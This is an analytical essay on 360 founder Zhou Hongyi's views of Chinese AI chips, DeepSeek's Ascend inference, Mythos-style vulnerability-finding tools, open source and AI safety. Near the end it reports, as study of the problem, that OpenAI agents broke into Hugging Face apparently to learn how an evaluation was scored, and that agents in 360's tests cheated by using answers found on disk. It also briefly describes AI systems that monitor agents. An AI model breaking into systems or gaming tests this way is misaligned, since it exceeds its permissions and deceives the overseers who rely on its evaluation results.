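The 72-millisecond difference measures how long one user waits, not how many users a card can serve. DeepSeek's median on Ascend was 277 milliseconds. If the Nvidia platform was faster, which the reports of Zhou's video do not specify, its median was 205 milliseconds and Ascend took about 35 per cent longer. Few users would notice the difference, but an operator can keep waiting times short by using more cards. If a card does 30 to 40 per cent of the work, the operator needs roughly 2.5 to 3.3 times as many for the same traffic.

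JRJ's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码* (2026) also reports lower revenue on Ascend, at 118 yuan per card per hour against 318 on the comparison platform. The financial site labels the article as AI-generated, so the 318 yuan figure needs some caution. If it is correct, Ascend earned 37 per cent as much as its rival, which is within the range Zhou gave for single cards. The reports of his video mention only the 118 yuan.

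Zhou himself said that revenue is not profit. Calculating profit would also require the price and lifespan of the cards, the cost of electricity and the share of each day the cards are in use. On these revenue figures, an Ascend card would have to cost about 37 per cent as much to own and run as its rival to earn the same return. For a Chinese company that cannot buy the rival chip, Ascend cards are worth running as long as they earn more than they cost.

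The results also come from a model that needs unusually little computing power to run. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 8 billion of them for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to the model description published by DeepInfra, a hosting company. Ascend might compare better or worse on a model that uses more of its parameters at once and so needs more computing power per token.

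#### Can others repeat it?

Zhou also saw a benefit in DeepSeek's decision to publish its code. He described CUDA as a moat that Nvidia had spent nearly 20 years building, but said it was "absolutely not the only road" to the future of AI. He thought DeepSeek had gone from using Chinese chips to helping build the software for them. He recalled that the United States had blacklisted Huawei, and said China was now connecting its chips, models and basic software into an AI industry of its own.

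DeepSeek said it was publishing the full source code, but Zhong told Cui that several parts of a complete online service were not yet public. They include the distributed cache, which stores earlier results across many machines. Without it, other companies could not easily reproduce the 97.2 per cent. The published code still saves them a lot of work, but it is written for Ascend. CUDA serves a huge range of programs, so the release is only a small step towards replacing CUDA.

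### Total computing power and training

At the end of the video, Zhou asked whether inference might be the breakthrough that reduces China's reliance on advanced foreign processors. DeepSeek's figures make this plausible for services like its own. But they cover only how quickly and economically the system serves users, not training, how many Ascend cards Huawei can make, or how much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on those cards.

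Running inference on Chinese chips could indirectly help with training. Zhong pointed out that if more services moved to Chinese hardware, companies could use the freed high-end chips to develop their next models. That is the best argument for the division of labour Zhou proposed in October, and the November rule makes it more pressing. But the gain is limited to the high-end chips that Chinese companies already have or can still rent.

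Independent evidence supports Zhou's view that China has much less computing power overall. Xie wrote in June 2026 that Meta alone had more GPU computing power than all Chinese AI companies combined. He gave no source or method, so the comparison is a rough indication at best. He also put Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own, at 10 trillion parameters, about six times as many as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. He blamed the difference on the shortage of high-end chips, though parameter count is only a loose guide to the computing power behind a model.

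Epoch AI has better evidence on which chips Chinese developers use. Its *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that, of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 per cent were trained on Western chips. Epoch also found that Chinese hardware was catching up. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system makes up for some of the weakness of its individual chips by linking hundreds of them together. But its network carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's equivalent, and common programming tools supported it less well. Both shortcomings matter most in training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results.

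This dependence may be easing. China Telecom, a state-owned operator, says it trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's own MindSpore software, according to the same JRJ article. If so, Chinese companies can train a large model entirely on Chinese hardware. That would make Zhou's idea that the use of American chips is "transitional" more realistic, although a single model of this size does not show that they could train a frontier model, or train one as quickly as their American competitors.

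## Why does Zhou say China must catch up, and by what route?

Zhou gives an economic and a strategic reason for China to catch up quickly. Since 2023 he has argued that AI will determine how productive and competitive countries are. In 2026 he added that China could not let Americans alone control AI that finds security flaws. He recommends specialised models, open source, low prices and systems that customers control, a route that suits the economic aim better than the strategic one.

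### The reply to the pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that studies technological risks to humanity, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4. Jiang reported that hundreds of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Zhou replied on 30 March, in the same post in which he said China was two years behind GPT-4. According to Liu Yukun in China Daily, Zhou wrote that not developing such models would be the biggest risk to security, because the models would start a new industrial revolution, raise productivity and make countries more competitive.

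This is a good argument against China giving up on large models, but the letter posed little risk of that. By Zhou's estimate, a six-month limit on anything stronger would have expired long before it affected Chinese companies. It would also have given them time to catch up. Zhou accepted part of this when he wrote that a moratorium would not hinder China from developing its own models.

He also predicted in the post that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might evolve into a new species. He said nobody had a definitive answer to AI's security challenges, but he thought it was too early to worry. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6, but there is no accepted test for machine consciousness, so his prediction can't be checked. Zhou's case for taking the danger seriously no longer depends on AI becoming conscious. In October 2026 he told Liu Xiangming that it was a mistake to think a machine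 without consciousness could not harm people.

Zhou repeated his slogan in July 2026, after the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. He said that development always came first for the AI industry and that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (雷, 2026, *周鸿祎亮相WAIC 2026*). This time he added that AI must stay safe, reliable and controllable, and he no longer suggested that it was too early to worry.

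The economic argument is a better reason to use AI widely than to own the best model. Four months earlier, Zhou had called existing base models good enough. If he was right, most productivity gains would come from using those models, and being some months behind the frontier would do China little harm. His strategic argument is a stronger reason to keep up.

### Mythos and the fear of one-way transparency

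On 24 June 2026, at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing, Zhou called Anthropic's Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". According to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, he said it had made finding software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, a hundred times faster and much cheaper. He argued that for 30 years the difficulty of finding valuable flaws had protected defenders, since only a few top experts and state teams could find them consistently.

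Zhou's main complaint was that China was excluded from Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic had let more than 40 organisations use Mythos to strengthen their defences. American organisations could therefore scan Chinese systems for flaws, Zhou said, while Chinese companies could not even see the tool. He called this a second "one-way transparency". The first was the period when foreign hacking groups hid in Chinese networks, a problem 360 had spent 20 years on, according to 成 (2026) in *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋 周鸿祎：漏洞发现能力正成为新的战略能力*.

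That month the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of a less powerful version of Mythos to all countries and all foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters report. Although the order did not single out China, it supports Zhou's point because it shows that Washington can cut off access to such a tool at any time.

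Zhou concluded that China needed its own Mythos. He said it would give the country a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", much as nuclear-armed states deter one another.

### 360's rival system

In the same speech, Zhou presented a tool called Tulongfeng as "China's version of Mythos", along with a second system, Yitianzhen, which automates defence. He said Tulongfeng was as capable as Mythos. 360 reported that it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of which Chinese authorities had confirmed. Reuters could not verify the claims.

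中金在线's *网络空间安全论坛开幕* (2026), which reads like a company release, reports that the total had passed 10,000 by 2 September, with 212 officially verified. The total had roughly tripled while the number of confirmed flaws had doubled, so the confirmed share fell from about 3 to about 2 per cent. Many of the unconfirmed flaws may be real, since checking takes time, but the confirmed flaws are much better evidence than the total.

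Neither number shows that Tulongfeng matches Mythos. Showing that would require testing both systems on the same software and counting the serious flaws each one found and missed. 360 has published no such comparison, and it could hardly have run one if Chinese companies had no access to Mythos. There is some outside evidence that 360 can find real flaws. In March 2026, according to DoNews, the founder of OpenClaw, a popular agent program, confirmed a flaw that 360 had reported, but that was three months before 360 launched Tulongfeng.

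Zhou admitted in June that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in "base capability". This is his only known figure for the gap since DeepSeek released R1, and he did not explain how he had measured it. His figure was much larger than the gap Bloomberg calculated for the same month and closer to the result of Artificial Analysis's harder tests in December, though the measures may not be comparable.

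Zhou said China had to start looking for flaws before its models caught up. 360 therefore combined weaker models with the knowledge of security experts, databases of known flaws and automated tools. He compared the American approach to raising a genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team. The idea is plausible because good tools and expert guidance can make up for some weakness in a model. But developers can give the same help to a stronger model, so the method offers no lasting advantage.

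360 has a commercial interest in this argument. Zhou used the speech to launch a partnership scheme that offers the two systems first to important Chinese technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The chipmakers Hygon and Phytium were among the first members. Mythos also threatens 360's older business. Shares in large American security companies fell sharply when the model appeared, and TMTPost's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出* (2026) quotes a warning that model developers would "mercilessly" eliminate traditional security companies. A national campaign to build a Chinese Mythos would help 360 replace the business it risks losing.

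### Would a Chinese Mythos deter attacks?

Nuclear weapons deter attacks mainly through the threat of devastating retaliation. Good defences can also deter an attack by making it likely to fail, and a tool that finds vulnerabilities mostly helps in this second way. Its owner can look for flaws in its own systems and repair them before an attacker finds them, which is what Zhou told the conference China should do.

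He also said that such a tool could bring an offensive advantage, which is closer to the nuclear comparison. But a government can't reveal a vulnerability and still count on using it later, as it can with a missile, because the other side can repair the flaw. China and the United States also use much of the same software, including Microsoft's Windows and Office, in which 360 says it has found old flaws. If China kept such a flaw secret so that it could retaliate, many Chinese computers would remain exposed too.

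Zhou has a partial answer, because he believes that nobody can ever find every flaw. If he is right, a country with a good tool could keep finding new flaws as its rivals repaired the old ones, and that ability would be the deterrent. It might deter other governments, but it would do little against criminals or attackers who expect to stay anonymous, and Zhou himself warned that Mythos had "democratised" cyberattacks.

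The defensive case for a Chinese Mythos is therefore much stronger than the case for deterrence. It also gives a reason for urgency, because an attacker whose tool is several months ahead has those months to exploit flaws the defender cannot yet find.

### Specialised models

Zhou set out the first part of his route in November 2024, when he advised most Chinese companies not to follow OpenAI. He told Zheng that he had been excited about general-purpose models a year earlier, but now thought they could reach the level of an undergraduate but not a specialist. Training them also took nearly all the public data on the internet, much of it poor. He wanted companies to use China's broad industrial base and supply chains to build models for particular industries.

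Zhou cited Google's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; and AlphaChip, which helps design chips. All three support the claim that a specialised system can be extremely good at one task. But Google was also developing general-purpose models, so its success is a poor argument for choosing one kind of system over the other.

Mythos is the best evidence against Zhou's view of general models. Anthropic did not build it only for security work, and 成 describes it as the company's strongest internal model. Zhou said in October that it found flaws that people could not. A general model had thus overtaken human specialists in Zhou's own field within two years of his remark about undergraduates. Specialised models still make sense for a company that wants a cheap system for a known task, but they give a country less protection against unexpected advances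 in frontier AI.

### Open source and low prices

By October 2026 Zhou was counting mainly on open source. He thought China needed time to catch up in chips and that its ecosystem would decide the contest, according to Liu Xiangming's introduction to their interview. He said open source was "absolutely certain to win" and claimed it had already put Chinese models ahead of American ones in usage and market share.

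The claim about usage has good support on at least one large platform. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and Chinese models' share of the tokens it processes rose from 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 to between 50 and 60 per cent in the summer of 2026, according to China Newsweek's *每月“烧掉”一套房？巨头被逼降价* (2026). But OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, who can switch models easily. In the same article, Liu Zhen, the head of the data company XSignal, estimated that Chinese models had only 3 to 5 per cent of the American enterprise market, up from about 1 per cent in 2025.

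Low prices explain much of this growth. Some Chinese models cost 90 per cent less than American ones, according to a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, relayed in 界面's *美媒：中国部分AI大模型比美国便宜90%，中国AI性价比拉满抢占美国市场* (2026). On Vercel, an American cloud platform for developers, open-weight models handled 29 per cent of tokens in June 2026 but accounted for less than 4 per cent of spending, according to 林 (2026), in *DeepSeek涨价背后*. The average token from an open-weight model therefore cost at most about a tenth as much as one from a closed model. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison is approximate.

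Zhou's own statements on price are harder to establish. The cost advantage of four to eight times attributed to him after the July conference comes from an article labelled as AI-written. 雷's report of his conference remarks mentions no prices, so the figure should not count as his.

Wide use does not necessarily bring Chinese developers much money. In April 2026, when his company used Anthropic's models, the American entrepreneur Ben Cera received an AI bill of nearly $1.2 million. By June he had cut his AI spending to about $100,000 by running models from MiniMax and Zhipu on rented processors. He could download the models, so the rent went to the owner of the processors. 林 notes that outside cloud companies deliver many open-weight models this way, and that MiniMax still makes large losses although 73 per cent of its revenue comes from abroad.

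Chinese developers have started to raise prices. In July, Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at 2.30 dollars per million tokens, the highest yet for a Chinese model, according to Goldman Sachs figures in 赵's *高盛点评Kimi K3*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost about a thirteenth as much, at 0.18 dollars, but DeepSeek introduced higher peak prices in August. Developers will have more money to train their next models if customers stay. If customers leave, the price probably attracted them more than the models did, and wide use will have done less for China's position than Zhou expects.

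### Sovereign AI

In October 2026 Zhou tied open source to what he calls "sovereign AI", meaning that the people who use an AI system control it. He applies the idea to countries, institutions, companies, households and individual devices. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and train it further on its own data without the data leaving the company. Zhou thinks this matters more as agents take over work, because they accumulate knowledge about the business. "The stronger AI gets, the more companies are at others' mercy," he told The Paper, calling that unacceptable.

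According to Liu Xiangming's introduction, Zhou expects the market to grow in stages. Chinese models would first serve countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and then American institutions that run them privately. Next, companies would adapt the models to their own work, and eventually the models would run in homes, robots and self-driving cars. He predicted that companies and households would use more than half of all tokens internally.

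Open-weight models protect customers from a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws its service, because customers who have downloaded a model can keep using it, although someone still has to train the next version. This independence also limits what China gains. A foreign government that runs a Chinese model on its own servers does not depend on China for each use and may pay the developer nothing.

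360 sells a "sovereign AI operating system", which some government bodies and companies already use. Caijing's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026) is nearly identical to The Paper's article but has a disclaimer classing it as company publicity. A customer who buys the system to avoid depending on a model supplier may come to depend on 360 for the software that controls the models.

### Publicity, rivalry and real danger

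Zhou is suspicious of American warnings about AI safety, but he believes that AI is dangerous. He told Liu Xiangming that American companies were "pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes". He said that in 2025 they had cited programming ability as proof of how advanced their models were, and that in 2026 they were citing the ability to find vulnerabilities. He added that no company now dared claim artificial general intelligence unless its model had escaped control or done some hacking.

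He also suspected the leaders of wanting tougher sanctions on China and rules too strict for latecomers to meet. These commercial motives are plausible, but a company can profit from a true warning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its findings show that at least one of these incidents was more than publicity.

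Zhou disagreed with people in China who, he said, see the warnings as a trap like the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme and think China should ignore them. He thought the companies had exaggerated many details, but he said loss of control was certain and only the amount of damage was in doubt. He compared the possible damage to the difference between a mouse escaping, which only means losing the mouse, and a tiger escaping, which can kill its owner.

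Zhou bases this on the use of reinforcement learning to train models. He believes that a strong enough goal overrides the moral rules that developers add afterwards. In 360's safety tests, he said, an agent that found the answers elsewhere on the disk would always use them to cheat. METR's findings support his account of how agents go wrong, since OpenAI's agents seemed to act mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. But a tendency to cheat in tests does not make serious loss of control certain.

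### Guarding AI with AI, or slowing down

Zhou wants more powerful AI as fast as possible, even though he considers loss of control certain, because he believes other countries and criminals will have dangerous agents whatever China does, and people are too slow to fight them. Skilled human hackers are rare, he said, but anyone with an 80-point AI hacker can make a thousand copies that never sleep. He argues that only other AI systems can stop them. 360 calls its approach "governing models with models". One part checks that the model and its output are safe, and the other monitors agents throughout their use so that a company can inspect, interrupt or block them.

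This makes his position consistent on defence, but it does not justify rapid progress in every kind of AI. Stronger agents also do more damage when they escape control, and the danger Zhou compares to raising a tiger would apply to China too.

Zhou says that all of today's models tend to pursue their goals by any means, which must include the models that act as guards. 360's system reduces this risk by leaving key decisions to people, but that brings back the slow human response the guards were supposed to replace. Ordinary mistakes can also defeat a security system. DoNews reported that 360 accidentally leaked a private key, a secret code that protects connections, from its own agent product in March 2026.

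Open source makes the problem harder. Zhou acknowledged that Americans fear it because it could give a petty criminal a hacking AI. He listed misuse among the ways AI goes wrong, though he thought people could contain it. But a developer cannot monitor or switch off every copy of a model it has published. 360 seems to recognise this in its own field, since it offers Tulongfeng to selected Chinese partners first, much as Anthropic did with Mythos.

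The case for slowing down is that it would give people time to repair flaws and test the guards before stronger agents arrive. Zhou's warning that self-improving AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it supports this case. The main objection is that a pause by one side does not stop the other, so China would still face Mythos if it paused alone. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called the 2023 proposal "a terrible idea", partly because he thought it was unrealistic unless governments stepped in. Jiang's article also quotes Ng's view that government intervention would be awful policy.

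A joint slowdown would avoid that objection. Zhou's comparison with nuclear non-proliferation explains why he distrusts such proposals. But a limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leaders first, as the 2023 letter would have done, and give China time to catch up. Nuclear powers have also negotiated limits on their own arsenals, so the comparison supports arms control as well as deterrence. Verification would be the hardest part, because a government can count a rival's missiles more easily than it can tell whether a laboratory is secretly training a stronger model.
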